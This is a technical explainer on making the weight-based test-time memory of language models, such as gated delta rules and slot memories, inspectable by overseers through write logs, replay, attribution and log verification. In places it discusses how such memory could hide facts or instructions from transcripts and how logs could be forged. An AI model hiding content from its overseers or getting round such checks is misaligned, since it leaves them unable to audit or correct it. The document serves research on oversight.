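# Designs for making test-time learned memory inspectable

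## How a model stores memory in weights, and why that memory is hard to read

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In most models, the weights stop changing when training ends. Anything the model takes in afterwards stays in its context window as text that a person can read.

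Some newer models also store information about their input in a small set of weights, or a matrix that acts as weights, which they change as they run. This is called test-time learned memory. Its size stays constant however long the input grows, which keeps its computing requirements low. Its contents are unlabelled numbers, so neither the model nor the people who oversee it can read them as text, and safety researchers worry that it could hold facts or instructions that don't appear in any transcript. Designs for making this memory readable differ a good deal, but they all have to work with the same few update rules, and most of their difficulties come from the arithmetic of those rules.

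### Fast weights and the attention cache

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea to systems of the early 1990s in which one network learned to program the weights of another. Ordinary training sets the slow weights, which then stay fixed. Fast weights change during use and hold recent input. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe them as a short-term memory that the slow network programs. The memory state is the current values of the fast weights.

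The slow weights do the programming by computing three vectors from each token, called the key, the value and the query. The key determines where to write, the value is what gets written, and the query determines where to read.

Standard attention, the transformer's central mechanism, uses the same three vectors but keeps every key and value. Irie and Gershman write this cache as two matrices that gain one column per token. To read it, the model compares the query with all the keys, turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Later tokens never alter an earlier column. Column 4,017 belongs to token 4,017, so an overseer can look up that token, delete the column and see how the output changes. The column is a vector that people can't read directly, and above the first layer it also reflects earlier tokens, but it still corresponds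 to one position in the text.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the cache, a list that grows with every token and takes longer and longer to scan, with a fixed-size state into which the model must compress the same context. Schlag and colleagues show that attention can move from the first to the second by dropping the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. Without it, attention computes V(KᵀQ) for each query Q, where the columns of K and V are the cached keys and values. This equals (VKᵀ)Q, and VKᵀ is a single matrix whose size does not depend on the number of tokens. A model that keeps only this matrix can discard the individual keys and values, but it loses the correspondence between cache entries and tokens.

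In the simplest case, the memory state is one matrix S per head in each layer. A head is one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel within a layer. The rows of S correspond to key dimensions and the columns to value dimensions, and a read with query q returns Sᵀq.

### The test-time training step

Sun and colleagues treat the memory as a small model f with weights W, and each incoming token as a training example for it. The write is one step of gradient descent:

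`W' = W - (learning rate) × gradient of ||f_W(k) - v||²`

The memory receives the key k and should output the value v. The squared error measures how far its output is from v. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase this error, so the update step moves them in the opposite direction. A read then runs the query q through the updated model to get f_W'(q).

The step above is the inner loop of learning, which runs during use. The outer loop is ordinary training, which shapes the slow weights, including the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, so that the inner steps help the model predict text. The value is a learned projection of the token, usually with fewer dimensions, so the memory receives only what proved useful in outer training, in a code that nobody specified. This makes the memory hard to inspect. A single step also does not store the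 value exactly. In a 125-million-parameter network, Sun and colleagues found that one step lowered the error on the current token without bringing it to zero.

Many systems update their memory once per chunk of tokens, because updating it after every token is slow on modern hardware. They compute all the gradients in a chunk from the memory's state at the start of that chunk. Sun and colleagues use chunks of 16 tokens. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 to 64 tokens as the usual range for memories of this kind. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LaCT whose chunks run to thousands of tokens. One update may therefore carry information from a phrase or from several pages.

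Some variants don't store key-value pairs. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) updates weights with the error in predicting the next token, so there is no value vector to look for. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes methods that add this kind of memory to an already trained language model by turning selected weight matrices into fast weights.

### The gated delta rule

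Suppose the small model f is a single matrix, so that f(k) = Sᵀk. If we halve the squared error for convenience, its gradient is k(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ, and a step with learning rate b gives

`S' = S - b k (S^T k - v)^T = (I - b k k^T) S + b k v^T`

where I is the identity matrix. This is the delta rule. The term Sᵀk is what the memory returns for the key before the write. The step removes it and puts v in its place, completely if b is 1 and the key has length 1, and partially if b is smaller. Schlag and colleagues brought the rule into this family of models because a memory that only ever adds new pairs has no way to correct an old one.

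Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much old memory survives each step:

`S_t = a_t (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + b_t k_t v_t^T`

The model computes both a_t and b_t from the input and reads the state by computing S_tᵀq_t. (Yang and colleagues use the transpose of this matrix, with keys along the columns.) When a_t is 1, the update is the plain delta rule, and when a_t is near 0, it erases almost all of the previous state. The gate a_t scales the whole matrix. If it stays at 0.99, about 37% of an old write remains after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000, even without interference from other writes.

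Large open models use this rule. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with versions up to 397 billion parameters, uses hybrid stacks in which three gated-delta layers are followed by one layer of full attention (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). The 27-billion-parameter version, released in February (Marie, 2026, *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*), has 64 layers, according to Qwen's model card. Of these, 48 are gated-delta layers, each with 48 value heads and a head dimension of 128. That makes 2,304 matrices of 128 by 128, or about 37.7 million numbers. The 16 attention layers cache 32,768 numbers for every token, so the whole memory state holds as many numbers as the cache for 1,152 tokens, while the model accepts 262,144 tokens without any extension.

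Kimi (2026) names Kimi Delta Attention as one of the two foundations of the architecture of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as the gated delta rule with a separate forgetting gate for each key dimension instead of one gate for the whole matrix. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use it, and K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, keeps all 69.

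### What Titans adds

A matrix can represent only a linear relation between keys and values. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replace it with a deep memory, a small network M that can have two or more layers, and update it with two coupled equations:

`U_t = η_t U_(t-1) - θ_t × gradient of ||M_(t-1)(k_t) - v_t||²`

`M_t = (1 - α_t) M_(t-1) + U_t`

The gradient measures surprise. It is large when the memory's output for the key is far from the value, so unexpected input changes the weights most. U carries part of the earlier surprise forward, as momentum does in ordinary training. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising steps, and the memory would then miss what follows. The last addition is forgetting, controlled by α, the share that the memory loses, which is the reverse of the gate a in the delta rule. To read the memory,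 the model passes a query through M without updating it. The experiments used models of 170 to 760 million parameters, in three arrangements that combine the memory with attention and one that omits attention.

With η at 0.9, a token's gradient still moves the weights at 35% of its initial strength ten tokens later, so the change at any one step mixes several tokens and is harder to inspect. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, prove that if the last layer of a deep memory is linear and has no bias term, a read still equals the initial state's contribution plus a sum of one term per write. These terms are hard to interpret separately because the earlier layers, which turn keys and queries into addresses, are among the weights that change. Older versions of the network computed the addresses of old terms, while the newest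 version computes the query's address.

### Two writes, worked by hand

A memory with two-dimensional keys and values is enough to show the main difficulties. In this example, the matrix starts empty and a = b = 1, so nothing fades and every write is complete.

The first write stores the value v1 = (3, 1) under the key k1 = (1, 0). The state becomes a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and reading with k1 returns (3, 1).

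The second write has key k2 = (0.6, 0.8) and value v2 = (0, 5). This key points partly in the same direction as k1, so the memory already returns 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6) for it. The delta rule subtracts that from the new value, which leaves a correction of (−1.8, 4.4). It then adds 0.6 times this correction to the first row and 0.8 times to the second. The state now has rows (1.92, 3.64) and (−1.44, 3.52).

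| Query | Read after the first write | Read after the second write |
|---|---|---|
| k1 = (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1.92, 3.64) |
| k2 = (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 0.6) | (0, 5) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (2.4, 0.8) | (2.4, 0.8) |

Reading with k2 returns exactly (0, 5), but reading with k1 returns (1.92, 3.64) instead of (3, 1), because writing the newer pair altered the older one. A memory that added the two pairs would have returned the wrong value for both keys, giving (3, 4) for k1 and (1.8, 5.6) for k2.

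The third query is an address that no token wrote to. It is at a right angle to k2, so the second write did not affect it, and it returns (2.4, 0.8), which is the first value at 80% strength with nothing mixed in. The first value is still stored, but it has moved to this unused address.

### The obstacles to reading

The first obstacle is that writes overlap. Keys avoid interference only if they are at right angles to one another, and Schlag and colleagues point out that a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys. Each matrix in Qwen3.5-27B has 128 key dimensions, but the model's input can run to a quarter of a million tokens. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on test-time memory in models of 1.3 billion parameters that had to retrieve an item hidden in a long text. When the item was a long random identifier, the gated delta model found it 84.2% of the time in 2,000 tokens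 and 27.6% of the time in 4,000. It found a simple pass-key 91.8% of the time even in 8,000 tokens. How much survives therefore depends on what the model is storing as well as on the length of the text, so an overseer cannot infer it from length alone.

The order and source of the writes are also lost. Making the same two writes in the opposite order produces a different matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), but the history can't be worked out from the matrix because many histories can produce the same one. For example, writing (1.92, 3.64) under the key (1, 0) and (−1.44, 3.52) under (0, 1) produces exactly the state of the worked example, although neither value occurred in it. Telling these histories apart requires information from outside S, either about the input or about what the model's keys and values usually look like.

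Choosing queries to inspect the memory is also hard. A read with k1 returns an ordinary vector, with no sign that it is a blend. An inspector can recover a 128-row matrix in full with 128 well-chosen queries, but this only reproduces its numbers. The harder task is to identify which directions correspond to something the model stored. For a deep memory, no such fixed set of queries recovers even the full mapping. Probing with the model's own keys helps less than one would expect, because Li and colleagues note that such a memory learns its mapping on keys but is then read with queries, which may come from a different region of the space. They project each query onto the earlier keys to correct this mismatch. An inspector who probes with keys may thus see answers that the model never gets.

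### Two inspectors, four tests

The model and its overseers have different kinds of access to the memory. The model reads it constantly, but only through the queries that its slow weights produce, and each result is a vector mixed into the rest of its computation. It cannot list what the memory contains. Overseers can copy the whole state, try any query, edit the numbers and rerun the input, but they don't have the learned code needed to interpret the values. A design that helps one may therefore not help the other. A chart of the matrix is no use to a model while it is generating text, and a model's report about its own memory is of limited use to an overseer who has reason to doubt the model.

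Four tests apply to every design, whichever inspector it is for.

Coverage is the share of the memory's content that a readout reports, and it depends on how that content is measured. Suppose a readout of the worked example reports only the second pair. Subtracting that pair from the matrix leaves about a fifth of its squared size, so the readout covers about 80% of the matrix by this measure. But it misses one of the two pairs the model read. A readout can therefore cover most of the matrix and still miss a small item that an overseer is looking for.

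A readout has fidelity if what it reports is in the memory and affects behaviour. It can fail the first condition by reporting something that is no longer stored. The statement "(1, 0) holds (3, 1)", for example, is true of the history but false of the current state. It can fail the second because an item can be in the state without doing what its form suggests. Liu and colleagues retrained LaCT models from scratch with the inner step reversed, so that every update worsened the fit between keys and values. Language-model perplexity, where lower is better, went from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries for the reads gave 16.18. Taking more inner steps at inference improved the fit but made the predictions worse. They conclude that these systems work as a learned mixing of past keys and values, not as storage and retrieval.

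That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence on one point. LaCT's loss favors alignment between output and value, so reversing the loss amounts to storing the value with its sign flipped. The memory still holds information about the input, and layers that train alongside it can flip the sign back, as Liu and colleagues say. LaCT also contains local attention, which, as Li and colleagues observe, makes the memory's own contribution difficult to isolate, and the experiments did not include the gated delta models now in wide use. Even so, the result shows that accurately recovering key-value pairs does not establish what the model does with them. Establishing that requires changing the reported item in the state and checking that the output changes to match.

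Readability is whether the intended inspector can understand the result. A printout of all 37.7 million numbers in Qwen3.5-27B's state has complete coverage and contains nothing that is absent from the memory, but a person can't understand it. Making it readable requires translating vectors into words, and the translation can include fluent sentences about content that the memory does not hold, so improving readability tends to put fidelity at risk.

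Making the memory inspectable can slow the model down, take up storage and reduce the model's ability. One copy of that state takes about 75 megabytes at two bytes per number, which is trivial to save once per conversation but a heavy load to save at every token. A readout that keeps every key and value needs a growing list, which the fixed-size state was meant to avoid. Designs that change the memory itself, for instance by keeping writes separate so that they stay traceable, may also leave the model less room to store things or make it worse at predicting text.

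## Write logs: recording what each update put into memory

A memory state doesn't preserve the order or source of its writes, but whoever runs the model can record both in a separate write log as the writes happen. This requires no retraining or change to the architecture. However, the log can grow large, a rerun may not reproduce the original numbers, and the recorded vectors may be hard to interpret.

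### Tokens, vectors and snapshots

The smallest log holds only the tokens that entered the model, in order, including the tokens it generated, because these pass through the memory too. The state at any point depends only on the tokens so far and the slow weights, so an overseer can recover the state at token 40,000 by replay, which means running the model over the first 40,000 tokens again.

For every write in every head, a vector log records the key, the value, and two numbers, a and b. The number a sets how much old memory remains, and b sets how strongly the new value is added.

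Snapshots are copies of the whole state taken at intervals. Companies that serve models already take them for speed, because many requests begin with the same text and a server can reuse the result of processing it. Attention layers allow this reuse at any token, but a delta-rule layer overwrites its state as it goes, so the server must keep copies. SGLang, a widely used serving program, keeps one every 8,192 tokens by default, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) describes storing states at a few chosen positions and recomputing the gaps. *PrefixChain* (2026) compresses the series of states like video, storing some in full and others as predicted changes. An overseer could use the same files, although nobody built these systems for oversight.

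A snapshot records the memory's state but not the updates that produced it. The difference between two snapshots 8,192 tokens apart combines the effects of 8,192 writes with the fading and erasing of earlier content. Resuming a hybrid model from a snapshot also requires the attention layers' cache for all earlier tokens.

### Tracing a read back to its writes

A vector log makes exact attribution possible under the gated delta rule. Let A_t stand for a_t(I − b_t k_t k_tᵀ), the matrix that fades and erases old content at step t. Each update is then S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + b_t k_t v_tᵀ. Applying this repeatedly from an empty state gives

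`S_T = sum over i of A_T A_(T-1) ... A_(i+1) b_i k_i v_i^T`

Liu, Qi and colleagues write the state in the same form. Reading it with a query q gives

`S_T^T q = sum over i of w_i v_i, where w_i = b_i k_i^T A_(i+1) ... A_T q`

Each w_i is a single number, so the read is exactly a weighted sum of all the logged values. The keys, the a's and b's, and the query determine the weights.

The calculation starts with r equal to the query and works backwards from the latest write. At write i, the weight is w_i = b_i(k_i · r). The calculation then replaces r with a_i(r − w_i k_i) and moves to the previous write. None of these steps requires multiplying large matrices.

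The earlier example stored v1 = (3, 1) under k1 = (1, 0) and then v2 = (0, 5) under k2 = (0.6, 0.8), with a = b = 1. The log gives the exact weight of each value in a read with k1. The calculation starts with r = k1 = (1, 0). The dot product of r and k2 is 0.6, so v2 has weight 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 k2 from r leaves (0.64, −0.48), whose dot product with k1 is 0.64, so v1 has weight 0.64. The read is therefore 0.64 v1 + 0.6 v2 = (1.92, 3.64), which matches what the matrix returned.

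The weights can't be read as percentages, because they add up to 1.24 here and can be negative. For example, a query of (0, 1) returns −0.48 v1 + 0.8 v2. Two writes with similar values and opposite weights can cancel, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect.

A weight also doesn't measure everything that a write did. In the read with k1, v2 contributes 0.6 × (0, 5) = (0, 3). Without the second write, the read would have been (3, 1), so the write changed the result by (−1.08, 2.64). The difference between these two figures is the part of v1 that the second write erased. A write whose value is zero contributes nothing to any read but can still delete what was there, so an overseer who wants to know why a model lost some information has to look at erasures as well as contributions. To do this with the log, the overseer can set b to zero for the suspect write, rerun the recurrence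 and compare the results. The comparison is exact only inside one head, with all the other logged vectors held fixed. In the real model, a different read would change the inputs of later layers and therefore what those layers write.

Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting gate for each key dimension, which requires only a small change. The log stores 128 gates per write instead of one, and the backward step multiplies each entry of r by its own gate.

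The arithmetic takes little compute, and the main burden is storing the vectors. Each write takes about 256 multiplications, so tracing one read in all 2,304 heads of Qwen3.5-27B back through 100,000 tokens takes about 59 billion, roughly what the model uses to process two tokens.

### How large the logs get

With keys and values of length 128, a head's state has 16,384 numbers and a logged write has 258. The log is larger than the state after 64 tokens and about 1,575 times as large after 100,000. If every head records its own key, a vector log for the whole of Qwen3.5-27B takes 594,432 numbers per token, about 18 times what the model's attention layers cache. It takes fewer where heads share keys.

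A middle option is to store the vector that enters each memory layer. The keys, values and gates are all projections of that vector, so the slow weights can regenerate them. For Qwen3.6-27B, whose state is about the same size, Liu, Qi and colleagues give the storage required as 480 KiB per token. The table compares the options, using their figures for layer inputs and periodic snapshots. For the vector log and the snapshot at every token, it assumes two bytes per number.

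| What the log keeps | Per token | For 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers | 4 bytes | 400 KB |
| A snapshot every 8,192 tokens | 19 KB | 1.9 GB |
| The input to every memory layer | 492 KB | 49 GB |
| Key, value, a and b of every write | 1.2 MB | 119 GB |
| A snapshot at every token | 75 MB | 7.5 TB |

The token log is about 300,000 times smaller than the vector log, but an overseer who has the slow weights can use it to recompute everything else in the table. It therefore makes sense to store the tokens, perhaps with occasional snapshots, and regenerate the vectors only for a stretch that somebody wants to investigate.

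Liu, Qi and colleagues went further and replayed only the recent past. Their system, SuffixReplay, stores layer inputs at one position in sixteen, and only at the entry to each group of memory layers, which takes 0.36 to 0.51 times the space of SGLang's snapshots. It then rebuilds an approximate state from the last few hundred stored positions, reasoning that the gates have faded everything older. On two long-text benchmarks, two Qwen models kept over 99% of their normal scores, while OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept 95.9% on one and 91.4% on the other. This is good evidence from real test-time memory that a model can work normally after an imperfect replay. It is weaker evidence that such a replay is adequate for inspection. The attention layers kept their full caches in these tests and could have supplied the older information. The approximation also drops small instructions from far back, which an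 overseer might be looking for.

### What replay needs

An exact replay requires the same slow weights, software and numerical precision. If the memory updates once per chunk, the chunk boundaries must also match. The arithmetic must run in the same order too, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

Computers round after each addition of floating-point numbers, the format that models use, so the order of a sum affects its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. On graphics processors, the order depends on how many requests are processed together, which depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, always taking the most probable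 next token, it got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which some gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City".

A replay avoids this kind of split because it feeds in the recorded tokens instead of choosing new ones, so only small numerical differences remain. Within one delta-rule head, these differences can't grow if keys have length 1 and a and b lie between 0 and 1, because every later step multiplies them by a matrix A that never lengthens a vector. Differences can still arrive from the layers below. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, rounding can change which ones process it. A close match is probably enough for a general view of what a state held, but a bit-for-bit match makes it easier to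 prove that a log and a state belong together.

Replay also introduces a difference because the model originally wrote its answer one token at a time, whereas a replay is fastest when it processes the whole transcript in bulk. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models with ordinary attention. For Llama 3.1 8B, the default mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, gave identical output scores at 53 of 384 positions. Its "batch-invariant" mode, which fixes the order of additions, gave identical scores at all 384. For Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant mode matched at 5 or 192 positions, depending on which attention code it used. The paper's own engine, which has machine-checked proofs of its determinism, matched at all positions for both models.

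There is less evidence for hybrids with test-time memory. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists Qwen3-Next-80B, which has gated-delta layers, as validated, but Qin and colleagues' results show that passing a batch test doesn't guarantee agreement between token-by-token generation and bulk processing. Zhu and colleagues' system, Unimatch, covers linear-attention layers and achieved this agreement on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B between a program that generates token by token and one that processes whole sequences for training.

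The original run has to be deterministic as well as the replay, so ordinary users bear the slowdown and not only auditors. Measurements of it vary widely:

- Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model. They took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after it improved the attention code.
- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%.
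- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use the slower code.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more latency with its own specially written code.
- Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, fixed the batch size and the shape of the protected request instead of rewriting the code. This added 0.5 to 0.8% to latency on five attention-only models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.
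- Zhu and colleagues found that forcing training and generation to add in one agreed order can cost up to 91% of training throughput. Unimatch avoids most of this, partly by adding integers, whose sum doesn't depend on order, and runs at 0.98 to 1.04 times the normal step time.

The newer figures suggest that determinism need not add much overhead, but most of them come from models without test-time memory. The methods with the least overhead also work only under certain conditions. Qi and colleagues' guarantee holds only for one hardware type, one set of software versions and one batch size, so an auditor would need to reproduce that set-up.

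### Checking that a log is true

An outside overseer usually gets the log from the company that runs the model and may have reason to check it. In the closest research, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how a developer could prove which data produced a set of weights in ordinary training. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier applies three kinds of check.

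One check retrains a segment between two checkpoints and measures how much the result differs from the reported one. Another uses the fact that a model fits data unusually well just after training on it, so an invented checkpoint lacks the expected pattern. A third ties the initial weights and the order of the data to a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which stops a cheat from arranging the data to reach a chosen result. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the less compute-intensive checks used about 1.3% of the training compute when they sampled 1% of the data. Retraining a segment revealed undeclared computer code that had been added to it, even though the code equalled only 5% of the segment's data. The methods miss small additions spread over few segments, including ones that plant a backdoor. The fingerprint defence also doesn't apply to test-time memory, because this is a form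 of online learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

Auditing is easier in some ways for test-time memory. Choi and colleagues ruled out rerunning the whole training process because it would take far too much compute, but rerunning one conversation takes about as much compute as the original conversation did. They also had to allow for hardware noise, which can hide small additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that different types of graphics processor can produce different weights from the same data in the same order, and proposes that the trainer give the auditor extra information to cancel out these differences. If the original run was deterministic, the auditor can treat any mismatch as a failure.

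A vector log is weak evidence of past writes, even when it reproduces the state perfectly, because anyone can produce a given 128-row matrix with 128 invented writes, one for each row. A token log is much harder to forge because the false text would have to produce all 2,304 states at once through the model's real slow weights. However, if the gates have faded an old write below the rounding error, a forger could in principle leave out its token and still match the final state of the memory. Fingerprints of snapshots taken during the conversation would reduce this risk.

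### Memories that are small networks

The attribution formula above assumes that the memory is a single matrix. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, by Liu and colleagues, extends it to many memories that are small networks.

We can write the memory as f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is the last layer, without a bias term, and φ is everything before it. One gradient step adds the outer product of the features φ(k) and a vector g to W, which has the same form as a delta-rule write with φ(k) as the key. In LaCT, g is the value times the learning rate. With a squared-error loss, g is proportional to the value minus the memory's output before the step. Momentum multiplies each write's term by a factor that depends on later steps. If φ stays fixed, logging the features, values, learning rates and momentum factors is therefore enough for exact attribution, as it is with a single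 matrix.

If the inner step also changes φ, the terms still add up to the read. But each write then also changes how the query addresses all the other terms, and the write's weight in the sum doesn't reflect that effect.

LaCT complicates this further by rescaling its weights after every update and orthogonalising each update, which means adjusting the matrix so that its main directions have equal strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling prevents a simple sum. But they orthogonalise each token's term separately and add the results, which in general gives a different matrix from orthogonalising the sum, so their formula for LaCT does not seem to be an exact token-by-token account. A log could recover terms that add up exactly by recording the factor by which each operation multiplied the matrix. However, that factor depends on all the tokens in the update, possibly thousands,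 so the share assigned to one token would also depend on the others.

These complications seem to bring little benefit. Liu and colleagues removed them one by one from a 760-million-parameter LaCT language model trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 16.43 to 15.93 when only the last layer changed during use, and stayed below the original figure as they also removed rescaling, the extra layers, the learned learning rates and momentum. Only when they removed orthogonalisation too did it rise to 16.80, 0.37 above the original. That last version is plain linear attention, which allows exact attribution for every token. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) also found that deeper memories and normalisation tend to hurt, in models of 160 and 410 million parameters. A single nonlinearity did help, but in their general formula it comes after the matrix, so the read is no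 longer a plain weighted sum.

Liu and colleagues argue against seeing memory as storage, partly because reversing the inner step or reading with keys instead of queries did no harm in the language-model tests already described. Results were similar in other tasks. In a model that generates new views of a scene, image quality was 25.94 decibels normally, 25.85 with the step reversed and 25.95 with keys in place of queries. In an image classifier, accuracy under the same three conditions was 79.34%, 79.61% and 79.18%. Liu and colleagues also plotted the scene model's keys and queries and found them in clearly different regions, the mismatch described earlier.

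Linear attention explains all of this, including the reversed step. Extra inner steps hurt because the rest of the model learned to work with the usual number. Keys can replace queries because φ changes between the write and the read, so the same key produces two different addresses.

These findings count against presenting a write log's key-value pairs as a list of what the memory contains. They don't count against attribution, which traces which values went into the vector the memory returned, and with what sign, without assuming anything about retrieval. An overseer should therefore trace the model's real reads instead of listing pairs. Liu and colleagues expect their result to cover Titans, which meets the conditions of their theorems, but they tested only LaCT and an image model called ViTTT, so it is less certain how far the result extends in practice.

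### What the weights leave out

Suppose the log shows that the value written at token 812 contributed to a read at token 40,000 with weight 0.3. That value is still a vector in a learned code, and above the first layer it also contains traces of earlier tokens. An instruction at token 500 could therefore reach the memory through the write at token 812, and the log would then point to the wrong sentence. Storing the source text with each memory slot, or a record of origin with each text note, makes passages easier to look up but doesn't by itself solve this problem.

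There are also too many weights for a person to read without a summary. After 100,000 tokens, one step of Qwen3.5-27B involves 2,304 reads with 100,000 weights each, or 230 million weights for each new token. The full set of weights provides complete coverage, but choosing what to include in a summary could again leave out a small item.

Later layers then transform each read before it affects the output. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tested how predictable the final effect is by making small changes to one head's memory state in Qwen3.5-0.8B and predicting how the score of a candidate next token would move. The prediction multiplied three things: the forgetting gates since the change, the match between the change and the query, and the match between the change and the token's output vector. For eight directions, it explained a median of 98% of the variation without any fitted parameters. It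 ignores erasing by later keys, and it worked best where the change was nearly at right angles to them. The formula failed on Mamba-2, which has a different write rule. In a related test on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, replacing the model's writes with learned substitutes worked no better than chance. In favourable cases, an overseer can follow a write from the memory to the score of a particular word, but can't tell from that score what fact or instruction the write carried.

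## Memory divided into slots that can be traced to their source

An overseer can use a write log to attribute a read exactly, but in a delta-rule memory nearly every earlier token contributes to every read, so the result is a list of thousands of small weights. Some designs shorten this list by replacing the small matrix with a large table in which each token reads and writes only a few rows, called slots. The overseer can then look up which tokens wrote to the slots used in a particular read.

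In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) of Sakana AI give the most direct evidence that this works. They trained 12-layer language models with about 112 million active parameters on 10 billion tokens, and inserted slot memories at two or three of the layers. These are real test-time memories, though the models are very small. Each memory has 262,144 slots, each holding a vector of 512 numbers. Three memories hold about 400 million numbers, over ten times as many as the whole delta-rule state of Qwen3.5-27B.

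### Finding eight slots among 262,144

Comparing each query with 262,144 separate keys would take too much compute. Product-key lookup, which *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced for memories that stay fixed after training, avoids this by building every slot's key from two halves:

1. The model splits the query, a vector of 512 numbers, into two halves of 256.
2. It compares the first half with a table of 512 half-keys and the second half with another table of 512. This takes 1,024 comparisons.
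3. It keeps the eight best half-keys from each table. They form 64 pairs, and each pair's score is the sum of its two halves' scores.
4. The eight best pairs give the slots to use. Half-key i from the first table and half-key j from the second point to slot (i − 1) × 512 + j.

This shortcut can't miss a higher-scoring slot, because replacing a half-key from outside the top eight with any of the eight better ones gives a pair that scores at least as high. A softmax then turns the eight scores into weights, and the read is the weighted average of the eight slots' vectors.

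Zhao and Jones score a half-key by its distance from the query instead of by the usual dot product, which can rise just because a key gets longer. With dot products, the memory often ended up using only a few slots and training failed. Scoring by distance also pulls each half-key towards the centre of a cluster of similar queries, so tokens that share a slot should tend to resemble one another, which helps anyone inspecting the memory.

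### How a chunk of text changes the slots

The memory updates once per chunk, normally 512 tokens. For each token, it should return the value vector of the next token, so a slot learns what came after a certain kind of token. Removing this shift hurt the model more than any other change that Zhao and Jones tried. The loss is

`L = sum over t of (g_t / 2) × ||v_(t+1) - r_t||²`

where r_t is the read for token t and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1. One gradient step changes the vector V_i in slot i to

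`V_i' = V_i + (1 / n_i) × sum over t of g_t w_(t,i) (v_(t+1) - r_t)`

Here w_(t,i) is the weight of slot i in token t's read, and n_i is the number of times the chunk's tokens used slot i. Slots that no token used do not change.

Dividing by n_i averages competing writes. Suppose two tokens write to the same empty slot, each with full weight and a gate of 1, and their targets are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The slot then holds (2, 2), which neither token supplied.

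One update also rarely stores a value completely, even without competition. If a read weights its eight slots equally and the gate is 1, the update moves each slot by an eighth of the error and closes only an eighth of the gap between the read and its target.

A second loss stops the model from relying on a few slots. For each table of half-keys, the model averages the tokens' weights over the chunk and shifts the half-keys to make this average more even. A single token's weight can still be concentrated on a few slots. On novels from the LAMBADA test set, a model used 32.1% of its slots in 32,000 tokens with this loss and 12.0% without it.

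The design uses the same query for writing and reading, which avoids the mismatch between keys and queries that makes delta-rule models harder to inspect. But the half-keys change during use, so a query may later read from different slots than it wrote to. An overseer therefore has to record each token's slots at the time of writing.

### Recall and forgetting

Zhao and Jones hid five identifiers, each with a six-digit number, in novels and asked the models for one of the numbers. The models had trained only on 4,000-token sequences, but the test texts ran from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The memory updated once after each complete reading.

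Models without full attention often scored below 10% accuracy after a single reading. A second reading raised accuracy above 50% in many cases, and further readings raised it above 70%. This fits the arithmetic above, since each update closes only part of the gap. Longer texts needed more readings. After two readings, one model's accuracy fell from over 70% at 4,000 tokens to 40% at 128,000, though extra readings recovered most of the loss. Full-attention models lost accuracy quickly when texts exceeded their training length. Four readings take about four times the compute of one.

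The memory was worse at keeping old material when the subject changed. Zhao and Jones had the models adapt in turn to six kinds of text from the Pile, a large public collection. Predictions on each new kind improved quickly, but in their conference slides Zhao and Jones summarise the result for older kinds as "fail to retain memory". An overseer who wants a history of what the model has read therefore still needs a log, because the table does not preserve it.

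### When the model uses the slots

The gate g_t also controls how much of the output comes from memory. The output is g_t r_t + (1 − g_t) v_t, so a token with a gate near 0 takes almost nothing from memory. The gate also scales the loss, so such a token writes very little to memory.

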